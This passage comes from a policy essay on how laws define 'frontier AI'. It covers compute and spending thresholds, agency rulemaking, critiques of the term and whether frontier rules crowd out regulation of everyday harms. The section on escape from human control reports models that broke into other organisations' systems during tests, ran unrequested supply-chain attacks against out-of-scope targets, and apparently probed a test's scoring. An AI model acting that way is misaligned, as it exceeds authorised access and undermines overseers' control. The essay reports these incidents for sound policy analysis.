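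Hooker would replace the fixed number with an annual ranking. Regulators would score models on an index of several measures and examine the top 5–10%, much as the EU sets its poverty line at 60% of median income. This would keep the number of models under scrutiny manageable, but that number would depend heavily on which models regulators ranked. Epoch's trend implied 88 new notable models for 2025, of which regulators would examine about four to nine. If they instead ranked the 324 models that Epoch thought likely to be above 10^23 FLOP, they would examine 16 to 32.

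A percentile threshold fits the relative meaning of "frontier" and has the same main drawback, which is that a dangerous model would no longer be covered once enough better ones appeared. A developer also couldn't know before training whether its model would qualify, because that would depend on what its competitors released. Cohere For AI's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on Hooker's essay, presents moving thresholds as one option, alongside clearer rules for counting FLOP.

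### Regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these difficulties by regulating companies instead of models. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

They compare AI with finance. A drug stays the same after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. A bank's products can become risky overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the bank, which is why many financial rules apply to the institution. AI developers seem closer to banks in this respect, since they keep changing their models and the systems around them after release.

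Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A company might fail to protect an algorithm that would let a rival state build powerful models, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, each trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. A rule that applied to the company could cover all of these cases. It would also matter less when an updated model counts as a new one, because the company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities it had found.

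A company could try to avoid the threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one. They also expect evasion to be obvious, because few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier. Their argument seems convincing, and SB 53 already counts affiliates' revenue together.

A harder problem is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies behind the leaders. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that company-based rules might then be inadequate and admit they have no very good answer. A spending threshold, like a compute threshold, also becomes outdated as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year and chip prices stayed the same, training that cost $1 billion would cost about $37 million three years later.

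Regulating companies is therefore a good way to supervise whoever leads the field, but it offers little protection against dangerous models from anyone else. Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a hybrid, in which training one model above 10^26 operations would subject the whole company to the rules. They see it as a sensible intermediate step. SB 53 resembles this hybrid, although most of its duties still concern the company's frontier models.

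### Letting an agency update the definition

Any measure a legislature chooses will need to be revised. Agencies can usually do this faster than legislatures, but a US federal agency may still take years. *Legal Considerations* sets out the usual steps. An agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, responds to them and issues a final rule, a process that takes several months to several years. The rule normally takes effect 30 to 60 days after it is issued. A White House office also reviews economically significant rules, which typically adds several months.

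If efficiency triples every year, a threshold that takes two years to revise will be out of date by a factor of nine when it takes effect. Agencies can skip some rulemaking steps for good cause. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on selling advanced AI chips to China. Congress can also shorten the process by statute, but public comments improve rules and give people outside government a say.

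Since *Loper Bright*, companies can also challenge an agency's revisions more easily unless Congress has expressly authorised the agency to define the term.

*Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical federal law based on the May 2024 draft of SB 1047, covering any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. An agency might calculate that 2 × 10^25 operations were enough to match that performance by 2027 and publish that as the new threshold. If the statute didn't expressly let the agency set a number, a company could sue, and the court would decide for itself what the statute meant. An agency that expected such a lawsuit might not revise the threshold.

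Express authority can also be too narrow. If Congress lets an agency adjust only the amount of training compute, the agency may be unable to respond when the important change is in how long models reason before answering. But very broad authority would let unelected officials decide which companies to regulate, and might conflict with two constitutional doctrines that limit how much power Congress can delegate.

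One of these, the nondelegation doctrine, currently requires only that Congress give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has used it to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935. Justice Neil Gorsuch has argued for a stricter version in which Congress makes all the important policy decisions and agencies fill in the details. The other is the major questions doctrine, which the Court first named in 2022. *Legal Considerations* expects the recent trend in the Court's decisions to make updates harder without clear authority from Congress.

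The safest federal statute would probably name the agency, require it to define "frontier model", and list the factors to consider, including training compute, efficiency and the compute used to answer queries. That would give courts clear instructions without tying the definition to one measure.

*Loper Bright* concerns federal agencies, so it would not have prevented California from giving a state agency this power in SB 53.

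## The objection that the term builds in assumptions about the future

Some critics would object to "frontier AI" even if legislators could define it perfectly. Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, calls on people to reject the term, and her subtitle puts "so-called" in front of it. Other writers have attacked ideas that often accompany it. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) review the unstated assumptions behind predictions of existential risk, in which AI escapes human control with catastrophic consequences. They note that such worries used to belong to science fiction and now shape debates. Wakefield (2026), in *Frontier Panic*, writes that AI has replaced climate change as the main perceived threat to the planet.

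These critics have different targets, but the objection about the future has roughly this structure:

1. Under the definition of July 2023, a model is frontier AI if it could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety.
2. In July 2023 nobody had shown that any general-purpose model had them.
3. The term therefore names a class of models on the strength of a guess.
4. When governments and companies use the name, people start to take the guess for knowledge.
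5. The word "frontier" makes this worse, because it presents AI as new territory that somebody is bound to occupy.
6. People should therefore stop using the term.

Premises 1 and 2 are true, and the white paper that introduced the definition conceded the second. Whether premise 3 is true depends on what "could" means. Premises 4 and 5 are about how people react to a word, so they need evidence of those reactions. Critics often add that talk of future dangers distracts from present harms, but that is a separate complaint, since it could be right even if every forecast came true.

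### Two readings of "could"

The white paper's definition covers models that "could possess" dangerous capabilities. "Could" may describe what people know, meaning that for all anyone can tell a model has these capabilities, or it may describe the model itself, meaning that it is able to do dangerous things.

Suppose a developer has trained a large model but not yet tested it. If "could" means that nobody yet knows what the model can do, the model is frontier AI today. If testers later find that it is no more useful to a weapon-maker than a search engine, and rule out the other dangers, it stops being frontier AI even though nobody has changed it. If "could" refers to what the model is able to do, the model was never frontier AI, and the developer didn't know that before the tests.

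The first reading fits the wording better. A model able to do something dangerous already possesses the capability, so authors who meant ability would not have needed "could". The first reading also lets developers know before training whether the definition covers their model, as the authors wanted. The main definition in Biden's executive order, which required high performance on dangerous tasks, is closer to the second reading.

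The critics are right that a model can enter the category before anyone has shown that it is dangerous, but that doesn't mean the category assumes danger. The police call a man a suspect before they know whether he committed the crime, and they were not wrong to do so if he turns out to be innocent. The complaint is still partly fair, because neighbours who hear that a man is a suspect may treat him as guilty, and readers who often hear about "frontier AI" may likewise forget that the definition covers models that only "could" be dangerous.

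The definition is also very loose on the first reading, because almost any untested model could have a dangerous capability if a remote chance is enough. The paper's appendix requires good reason to think that a model might be sufficiently dangerous, which excludes wild speculation, but it sets no minimum probability. Two people could accept the definition and still disagree about nearly every model if one sets the threshold at one in ten and the other at one in a million.

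### The case for acting on a forecast

Supporters of the 2023 definition can reply that a rule about testing has to apply before anyone knows the results. If a law covered only models with proven dangers, nobody would have a legal duty to look for the dangers in the first place. The UK government's 2023 guidance openly describes company safety policies as a way to prepare for "potential future, more dangerous" risks.

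A precautionary rule can be justified even if the danger is unlikely. Suppose testing a model costs $5 million and would prevent a $1 billion disaster if the model were dangerous. The test is worth its cost if the chance of disaster without it is above 0.5%, because 0.5% of $1 billion is $5 million. If testers would catch only half of such cases, the threshold rises to 1%, so a regulator who is 98% sure that the model is harmless should still want the test.

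The same arithmetic can justify almost any precaution if the imagined disaster is large enough. If the damage would be $1 trillion, the $5 million test pays for itself at a chance of one in 200,000, which nobody can distinguish from zero for a new technology. Critics are right to distrust arguments that rest entirely on the size of the imagined harm. The case for precaution is much stronger when the harm is a familiar kind and there is some evidence of how a model might contribute to it.

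*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* refers to the Collingridge dilemma, the difficulty of regulating a technology early, before people understand its effects. Legislators who choose their terms at that stage may also name the wrong thing. This is a reason to make definitions provisional, but that is hard to combine with the certainty that companies want.

#### Lazar's defence of limited anticipation

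In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar defends studying the effects of future AI, within limits. He takes several of the critics' points seriously. People who study the effects of powerful future AI have to agree, at least partly, with the companies that profit from claims about its power. If they consider only the worst outcomes, they have no advice for the much more likely worlds in which AI changes society without destroying it. They also tend towards technological determinism, the belief that one can predict a technology's effects on society from its internal properties alone. Lazar considers much of the theory of existential risk deterministic in this sense, because some of its supporters think superintelligent AI would end human life whatever world it entered.

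Lazar nonetheless thinks anticipation is worthwhile when a technology is progressing quickly, may spread soon after it is invented, could turn out very well or very badly, and is still open to influence. He accepts that the condition about rapid spread is contentious for AI, since Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that research often takes a long time to reach people as products. He answers that companies that build or finance the most advanced models also own much of the software people already use, so they can send a new model to billions of people in an update.

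His limit is what he calls the "technological horizon", the possible futures that people can understand reasonably well from today's AI and institutions. Within it, researchers can ask which features of a plausible system would make particular harms or benefits more likely. For example, AI agents might remain unreliable for years, match a competent computer user, or greatly surpass people, and researchers can study the effects of each without predicting which will happen.

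Most of the white paper's forecast falls within these limits, because it concerned the next generation of an existing kind of model and dangers involving laboratories, computer networks and political debates that already existed. A superintelligence that ends human life in any possible world would probably fall outside the limits. Lazar uses the phrase "frontier artificial intelligence" without first settling whether truly transformative AI lies within the horizon, which he treats as a further question.

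Lazar's main example of successful anticipation is less convincing. Researchers warned that automated decisions would discriminate against minorities. The harm has so far been smaller than their work might have led people to fear, and Lazar credits the warnings for this. He may well be right, but he doesn't measure how much they contributed. The same reasoning could excuse any failed forecast of harm, because its author can always claim that the warning helped prevent the harm.

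Tech Policy Press' *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever Receding Horizon of the Future* similarly argues that alarm about AI is unfalsifiable, since nobody can disprove something that hasn't happened yet. This criticism is fair when a warning gives no date and doesn't describe the harm. It is weaker against the white paper, which listed four specific capabilities. No test could refute the claim that a model "might" have had one of them, but after three years it is possible to check whether later models acquired them.

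### Unproven, improbable and presupposed

Critics of the term "frontier AI" often conflate three claims that each need different evidence: that the technology's dangers were unproven in 2023, that those dangers were improbable, and that nobody can use the category without believing in them.

The dangers were unproven, but that is only weak evidence about how probable they were. The white paper was most concerned with models that did not yet exist, so one would expect no proof whether or not those models were going to be dangerous.

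The claim that the dangers were improbable is also a forecast and needs its own support. Jack Stilgoe, whose remarks on the term's origin appear in Making Science Public, called the risks on the Bletchley summit's agenda "mostly imaginary". The UK government was more careful in its foresight paper for the summit. It found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI, and reported that many experts thought such a threat highly unlikely. For the threat to arise, AI systems would have to outpace efforts to make them safe, gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched off. Experts who thought this combination very unlikely could still expect serious cyberattacks, which require none of these conditions.

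Critics also don't have to think the dangers are improbable. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp say they take even the long-term risks of powerful AI seriously. They object to both extreme optimism and extreme pessimism because neither addresses who is responsible for what AI does. They criticise talk of artificial general intelligence more than talk of "frontier AI", but much the same objection could apply to either.

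The claim that the category presupposes danger is true, at most, of definitions that mention danger. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* uses the relative definition, under which frontier models are those that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A reader who thinks that every existing model is harmless can accept this definition without contradiction. The paper notes that Helfrich has criticised the term but still uses it.

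Compute-based definitions do not depend on the claim either. Determining whether Grok 3 is a frontier model under California law requires an estimate of its training operations, but no judgment about biological weapons. Critics could correctly reply that the legislature chose the threshold of 10^26 operations because it expected danger above it. But that forecast is part of the argument for the law, so opponents can dispute it without disputing the term. The definition would still be accurate if no model above the threshold ever proved dangerous, though the law would then be largely pointless.

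*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) shows how researchers can use the category while leaving open whether the systems in it are dangerous. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The paper describes one kind of safety case, which uses tests for dangerous capabilities to argue that a frontier system isn't capable enough to cause catastrophic harm. That claim could be true under the relative meaning of the term, but under the July 2023 definition, proving it would also prove that the system was not frontier AI.

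Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, makes the more general objection that people use "artificial intelligence" as if it referred to a coherent set of technologies that exists already or soon will, when it doesn't. If she is right, "frontier AI" has the same problem however "frontier" is defined. A compute threshold partly answers this objection, because it identifies a definite list of models even if "AI" in general has no coherent meaning.

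### The four dangers of 2023 and later evidence

The white paper's four dangers were biological or chemical weapons in the hands of non-experts, cyberattacks, persuasive disinformation, and escape from human control through deception. By late 2026 the evidence was much stronger for some of these than for others.

#### Biological weapons

The closest test of the biological danger is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to either the internet alone or the internet and language models from mid-2025. The participants attempted a series of harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core series, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

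With about 76 people in each group, those percentages represent roughly four and five people. So few finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The group with language models did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant either. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.6 (a large help).

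This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence about later models. No comparable laboratory trial of a 2026 model seems to have appeared.

Developers' own assessments have become more worrying, but they concern well-resourced groups rather than non-experts. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Well-resourced groups may already employ scientists, so neither statement shows that a non-expert could make a weapon. Both statements are also self-reported, and the direction of any bias is hard to guess, because Anthropic might want its model to look impressive or might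 want to avoid stricter safeguards.

#### Cyberattacks

The evidence on cyberattacks is the strongest, partly because some of it comes from outside the companies. The UK AI Security Institute, the successor to the AI Safety Institute, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which compromises software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked either model to carry out the attack, and its targets were outside the task's scope.

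The whole network was simulated, and the publicly sold version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. The result therefore shows what the model can do when nothing stops it, which is what a test of dangerous capabilities should measure, but not how much harm an ordinary customer could do.

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI said Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level for cyber risk in its safety policy, and let only a small group of testers use the model's full abilities. Seven months earlier the company had treated a model as "High", the level below, for the first time, and only as a precaution. OpenAI made the "Critical" judgement itself, under its own policy. The claim is more credible than most of its kind because it led the company to withhold part of a product, although an alarming label can also be good publicity.

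There seems to be no public evidence that a criminal has used one of these models to cause harm on the scale of the white paper's "severe risks".

#### Persuasion

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), reports that AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The donations were real money, which makes the result more convincing than a survey of opinions. The work came from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, so it doesn't depend on a developer's assessment of its own product.

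But asking for a donation is very different from spreading personalised disinformation. Study participants have agreed to a conversation, whereas most voters ignore most political messages. Lazar points out that some people prematurely expected synthetic content to destroy democratic institutions by itself, and that research on political and commercial microtargeting (advertising tailored to small groups) finds modest effects, if any. AI models can evidently persuade people, but there is much less evidence that this has disrupted a society.

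#### Escape from human control

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems without authorisation during cybersecurity tests. In July, Wakefield described the OpenAI case as an attempt to steal the answers to a test. METR investigated that case independently and judged in its August report that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test's scoring worked.

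These incidents make it hard to dismiss loss of control as science fiction, but they fall well short of the existential threat that the UK government described in 2023. The models got past some of the measures meant to contain them, which meets part of the government's first condition. Nothing public suggests that they gained lasting control of critical systems or prevented anyone from switching them off. The 2023 definition also referred to deception, and a model can break out of a badly isolated test without deceiving anyone. Much of the public information about these cases still comes from the companies, which hold the records.

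#### What the later evidence does to the objection

Premise 2 justified caution in 2023, but it is a poor reason to reject the term now. Some models probably already meet the danger-based definition of "frontier AI", at least for cyberattacks, and some of the test results come from a government body. The premise may still hold for biological weapons in the hands of non-experts.

"Frontier AI Regulation" was also rather early. It advised regulators to assume that the next generation of models might be dangerous enough to need regulation, but the best evidence of such danger comes from models released about three years later. A critic could fairly say that the term implied more urgency than the next models justified. The authors could answer that a legislature needs roughly three years to pass a law and bring it into force.

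### The metaphor of the frontier

Premise 5 is about the word "frontier" itself, and would apply however the term is defined. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a review of metaphors for AI, lists "frontier model" among terms for how people relate to AI, alongside "tool", "animal" and "slave".

The fullest criticism of the metaphor is *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, first published in Jacobin. They argue that frontiers have given Americans a "permission structure" for imperialism and exploitation, a story that makes acceptable what people would otherwise condemn. In 1893 the historian Frederick Jackson Turner attributed the American character and system of government to westward expansion. Almost a century later, Patricia Nelson Limerick and other historians drew attention to what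 that story left out. In their account, white settlers used the frontier as a polite excuse for taking what they wanted from other people.

Schneier and Sanders see several parallels between the frontier and AI. Gold miners in 1840s California trespassed on public land, yet could stake private claims to its minerals and use its water. AI companies train models on copyrighted work with untested legal justification and have so far kept the benefits. OpenAI paid dozens of Kenyan workers little more than a dollar an hour to process training data, which included graphic descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. Schneier and Sanders add that low wages are not slavery. They argue more broadly that frontiers seem to promise free growth because the harm falls on others. With AI, they mention underpaid workers, the climate and people who lose their jobs to automation.

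These are serious complaints about how companies behave, but they don't show that the word "frontier" encouraged the behaviour. The Kenyan workers helped build ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, before any government had made "frontier AI" a category. Uber and Airbnb, two more of the essay's examples, got around taxi and hotel laws without talking about frontier models. The prospect of large profits is enough to explain all these cases. None of the essay's main remedies, such as publicly owned AI and better pay for data workers, depends on a change of vocabulary.

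The essay is also mostly about the broad idea of AI as humanity's next frontier, whereas statutes usually use "frontier" to introduce a list of duties. That use fits poorly with the idea that the word gives permission. Schneier and Sanders could reply that such laws do give a kind of permission, since California lets a company keep building larger models as long as it publishes the required documents.

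Another version of the complaint is that the metaphor presents expansion as a given. If AI has a frontier, somebody will presumably advance it. People then argue about who will do so first and how safely, and seldom about whether anyone should. EUI's *Frontier AI power and the public interest* notes that the officials behind the international initiatives of 2023 described frontier AI as bringing humanity to a historical turning point. Such language makes the arrival of more powerful AI sound like an event to prepare for, when it also depends on decisions that companies and governments could make differently.

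The use of the word in 2026 only partly supports this complaint. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" and Amodei's essay used the same metaphor to argue for slower development, so the metaphor doesn't prevent people from asking for restraint. But pacing something still means moving it forward, so a campaign to stop developing more capable models altogether would probably want a different word.

#### The leading edge

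Defenders can answer that "frontier" in science simply means the leading edge of knowledge. The dictionary entry that Making Science Public quotes gives this sense, and the early Chinese examples were equally neutral. Economists use "production frontier" to mean the most that a firm can produce from given inputs, with no suggestion of colonisation. Most uses of "frontier model" seem to be neutral in the same way.

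However, the two senses have been mixed in American science policy for a long time. Vannevar Bush's 1945 report on government support for research was called *Science, the Endless Frontier*, and President Roosevelt's letter requesting it referred to pioneering new frontiers of the mind. Early internet enthusiasts borrowed the same image. Schneier and Sanders give the example of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties organisation founded to protect users' rights, which also shows that people with quite different politics can use the metaphor.

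The reply about the leading edge therefore describes what most speakers mean, but listeners may still understand the term differently. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) makes this point about words such as "understanding" and "intelligence". Researchers may say they intend only a technical sense, but people predictably take such words literally, and the paper regards continuing to use them as a form of wilful disregard. It also argues that the confusion tends to benefit powerful organisations. The argument applies to "frontier" only if listeners take it to mean danger, conquest or inevitable progress, and the paper's evidence concerns other words.

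### Evidence that the word changes judgements

No published experiment seems to have tested whether calling a model "frontier AI" changes how people judge it. The available evidence is about other terms or about framing in general.

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* argues that even definitions that seem neutral influence policymakers, because every definition treats some feature of a technology as the most important. That seems plausible, but the most relevant study it cites, by Krafft and colleagues, was about the word "AI" and suggested only that some definitions might influence policymakers.

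*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the risks of describing AI in human terms. It cites Melanie Mitchell, who warns that phrases such as "AI thinks" can mislead scientists as well as the public. She draws on Drew McDermott's idea of "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who names a piece of code UNDERSTAND may come to feel that the program understands, though the name doesn't change what the code does. The word "frontier" might have a similar effect if an official who has set up a frontier AI team starts to see frontier risks everywhere. But "frontier" doesn't attribute a mind to anything, so findings about human-like language may not apply.

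Some of the history counts against the term having a strong effect. Sunak turned the UK taskforce towards safety before the government renamed it, and Cohere put "frontier" in the title of a framework mainly about ordinary commercial risks. In both cases, people seem to have set their priorities first and then used the word to suit them. But these are only two cases, and a weaker influence on the many people who didn't choose the word would be much harder to see.

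It is also hard to learn much from how people use the term. If officials who say "frontier AI" worry more about catastrophe than those who say "general-purpose AI", the term may have alarmed them, or they may have adopted it because they were already alarmed. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving randomly chosen groups the same description of a model with different labels, then asking how dangerous the model is and whether its developer should need a licence. Testing officials or legislators would be more informative than testing the general public, because critics worry about policymakers' judgements. One group should also read the definition along with the label, because a clear definition might remove any effect of the label.

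Until somebody runs such an experiment, premises 4 and 5 remain reasonable suspicions. Anyone who shares them can take a simple precaution that *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* recommends for AI in general, which is to describe systems by the particular capabilities that people have shown them to have. "A model that completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29% of tests" is clumsier than "a frontier model", but it contains no forecast and leaves the reader to decide how worrying the result is. This would not work for a law that has to cover models before anyone has tested them.

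## The objection that the term distorts regulatory agendas

Someone who accepts all the forecasts of 2023 may still object to the frontier category, because regulators who concentrate on a few very capable models may neglect the ordinary software that already helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Ritchie and colleagues mention two early complaints of this sort, that frontier regulation would centralise power and, in a complaint they attribute to Helfrich, that it would direct effort towards speculative risks to national security.

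The objection combines three claims:

- The category selects a few catastrophic risks and leaves out discrimination, surveillance, and harm to workers and consumers.
- Attention to those few risks displaces regulation of the others.
- The leading AI companies gain from the category.

Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a law against drunk driving doesn't cover burglary, but it doesn't stop legislators from addressing burglary.

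### The harms that frontier laws leave out

The claim about selection is the easiest to check, because the statutes define the harms they address. The definitions in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act include only mass casualties or billion-dollar damage from a single incident, caused in one of a few listed ways.

Suppose hiring software wrongly rejects 200,000 applicants because of their race, and each loses $10,000 in pay. The total loss is $2 billion, twice SB 53's figure. It still wouldn't count, even if a court treated lost pay as lost property, because discrimination is not one of the listed kinds of conduct. The Act leaves discrimination out whatever its scale. (The software would probably be far too small to be a frontier model anyway.)

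Other common worries do not meet the threshold for similar reasons. A police force could use a frontier model to follow everyone in a city without anyone dying or losing property. If a companion chatbot contributed to the suicides of 60 users over a year, those would be 60 separate incidents, each far below the threshold.

The selection claim is therefore true of the US frontier statutes but less true of the word "frontier" itself. Cohere and Nvidia both included discrimination in their frontier frameworks, and a legislature that used the relative meaning could require the most advanced models to be tested for biased answers.

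The practice of limiting safety to a short list of harms is also older than the term "frontier AI". *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) compares what "safety" means in AI with what it means to engineers in established fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Those engineers have traditionally counted harm to human health, property and the environment. In AI, people have extended the word to other kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and existential risk, and to milder harms, such as those to mental wellbeing. Fearnley and Habli don't say whether this is progress. By the engineers' standard, SB 53's list of deaths, injuries and property damage is fairly conventional, though it omits the environment. Critics who want safety laws to cover injustice may be right, but they are asking to broaden the traditional concept, so they can't say that frontier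 laws narrowed it.

The best case for organising regulation differently comes from two US advocacy groups, the Consumer Federation of America (CFA) and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). In *Specific Terms for Specific Risks*, Williams and Winters (2025) want lawmakers to name a particular technology, a setting in which people use it, or a harm it is causing. They list dozens of candidates, including résumé scanners, algorithms that decide on health coverage, software that recommends rents, and licence-plate readers. They argue that lumping these together with new technologies whose risks nobody knows turns every bill into a referendum on technological progress, and that legislators then hesitate to fix harms that people have documented for years.

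They give three examples of laws that would avoid this:

- a criminal ban on making or distributing sexual deepfakes of people who haven't consented;
- a duty on developers to test automated decision systems for accuracy and bias before anyone uses or sells them;
- a ban on chatbots conducting therapy or other work that requires a licence.

Each can be understood without knowing how much compute a model took to train. But Williams and Winters criticise the catch-all term "AI" and don't discuss "frontier AI". SB 53 does rather well by their standard, since it identifies a type of technology by a number and lists the harms it addresses. Their argument counts against a frontier law only if legislators treat that law as their answer to AI in general.

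### The protests over Bletchley

The first prominent example for the displacement claim was the Bletchley summit of November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control. The fourth covered the effects of frontier AI on society, including elections, bias and inequality.

Jack Stilgoe, who was due to take part in the summit, wrote that it should discuss "people's actual hopes and fears for AI". According to Making Science Public, he and others planned a fringe event for the day before the summit, on subjects such as policing and borders, workers' rights, education, privacy and the climate. The Institute for the Future of Work held its own meeting on how AI was already changing jobs. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI at Sheffield, objected that looking for risks that might never exist "distracts from the fundamental problems".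 He said that systems used in policing, job interviews and airport surveillance had already proved inaccurate and prejudiced.

More than 100 organisations and individuals also signed an open letter to Rishi Sunak, coordinated by the Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and the campaign group Connected by Data. They called the summit a missed opportunity and said it marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. They cited people who had been dismissed from their jobs or unfairly profiled for loans by algorithms.

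The protesters were right about the agenda, but an agenda for a two-day meeting is weak evidence about regulation. The British record before 2023 suggests that there was little regulation for the frontier category to displace. As Ritchie and colleagues recount, a Commons committee raised concerns about biased AI in 2016, and a Lords committee decided in 2018 that the real risks were "far more mundane" than superintelligence. For years the government's AI policy was mostly about bias, transparency and jobs, but the government relied on existing regulators and passed no general law on AI discrimination. In 2022 it was still asking those regulators to prefer guidance and voluntary measures.

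### The UK institute's change of remit

In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. When the institute opened in 2023, its published plans had covered biased outputs and other effects on society.

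This is better evidence than the summit, because a public body with money and staff gave up a subject that critics cared about. It is less clear that the frontier category was responsible, since the institute had worked on frontier models from the start and had still studied bias. The politics changed in 2025. Labour wanted growth and good relations with a new US administration that disliked AI safety and content moderation, and the announcement came days after Britain and the United States had refused to sign the Paris summit's statement.

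The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, whose work included AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. That is a present harm, so ministers weren't simply swapping present problems for future ones. Britain's data protection and equality regulators kept their powers over discrimination. The most likely loss is public research into bias in the leading models, which those regulators would struggle to do themselves.

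### Whether one worry crowds out another

Critics of existential-risk talk made the displacement claim well beyond Britain. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* examines, urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today". In the magazine *Noema* that July, Blake Richards and three co-authors suggested that the displacement might happen because people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. Bareis and colleagues report similar complaints about resources and cite critics who think bills such as SB 1047 steered US debate towards speculative threats.

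Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this objection in three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The researchers then measured how worried participants were about different risks.

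People were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. The headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about it but no less concerned about present harms. Hoes's sympathies make the finding more credible. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that she announced it with a reference to "sci-fi doom", a phrase an advocate of existential-risk research would be unlikely to use. In a University of Zurich press release, she said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

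The experiments are good evidence about public attitudes but only indirect evidence about legislation. Someone answering a survey can worry about two things at once, but a legislative committee has a fixed number of hearings, and its staff can draft only so many bills. Reading a few headlines is also very different from spending three years in meetings about frontier AI. And the experiments tested stories about existential risk, which need not use the term "frontier AI".

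### The EU's postponement

The EU seems to offer a clear case of displacement. Its AI Act classes as high-risk many systems used in hiring, credit, education, policing and border control. Companies that supply these systems must manage the risks, check their data for bias and make human oversight possible. Most of these duties were to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amending law postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk, began in August 2026 as planned.

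So the rules for the most advanced models went ahead while people applying for jobs and loans had to wait. There are at least three other explanations, though:

- The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply with the high-risk rules were late, and the Commission gave this as a main reason for the delay. Developers of general-purpose models already had a code of practice.
- The high-risk rules affect far more companies, including many European ones, which lobbied for relief at a time when EU leaders were anxious about competitiveness.
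- A few large developers, most of them American, had fewer friends in Brussels to ask for a delay on their behalf.

The details also fit poorly with the claim of displacement. The rules that went ahead cover general-purpose models of all sizes and include duties on copyright and on summarising training data, neither of which concerns catastrophe. The amending law also banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate imagery made without consent, which would be odd if the EU had lost interest in everyday harms.

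The order of events also counts against displacement. Bareis and colleagues note that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the warning about extinction from AI in September 2023. The EU still adopted the high-risk rules the following year, and postponed them only after competitiveness had become the main theme of its technology policy.

### The US states

If the focus on frontier AI displaced work on other harms, US states with frontier laws should be doing less about those harms. So far the opposite pattern is at least as visible. California and Illinois both have frontier laws, and Maldonado points to California's rules on automated decision-making technology and to amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act. Colorado, the state that weakened its rules on automated decisions, has no frontier law.

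Colorado's original AI Act, passed in 2024, required companies to guard against discrimination by high-risk systems. xAI and the US Justice Department challenged it in court. Before any judge ruled, the legislature replaced it, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a version based mainly on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuit and federal pressure explain the change much better than a focus on frontier AI does.

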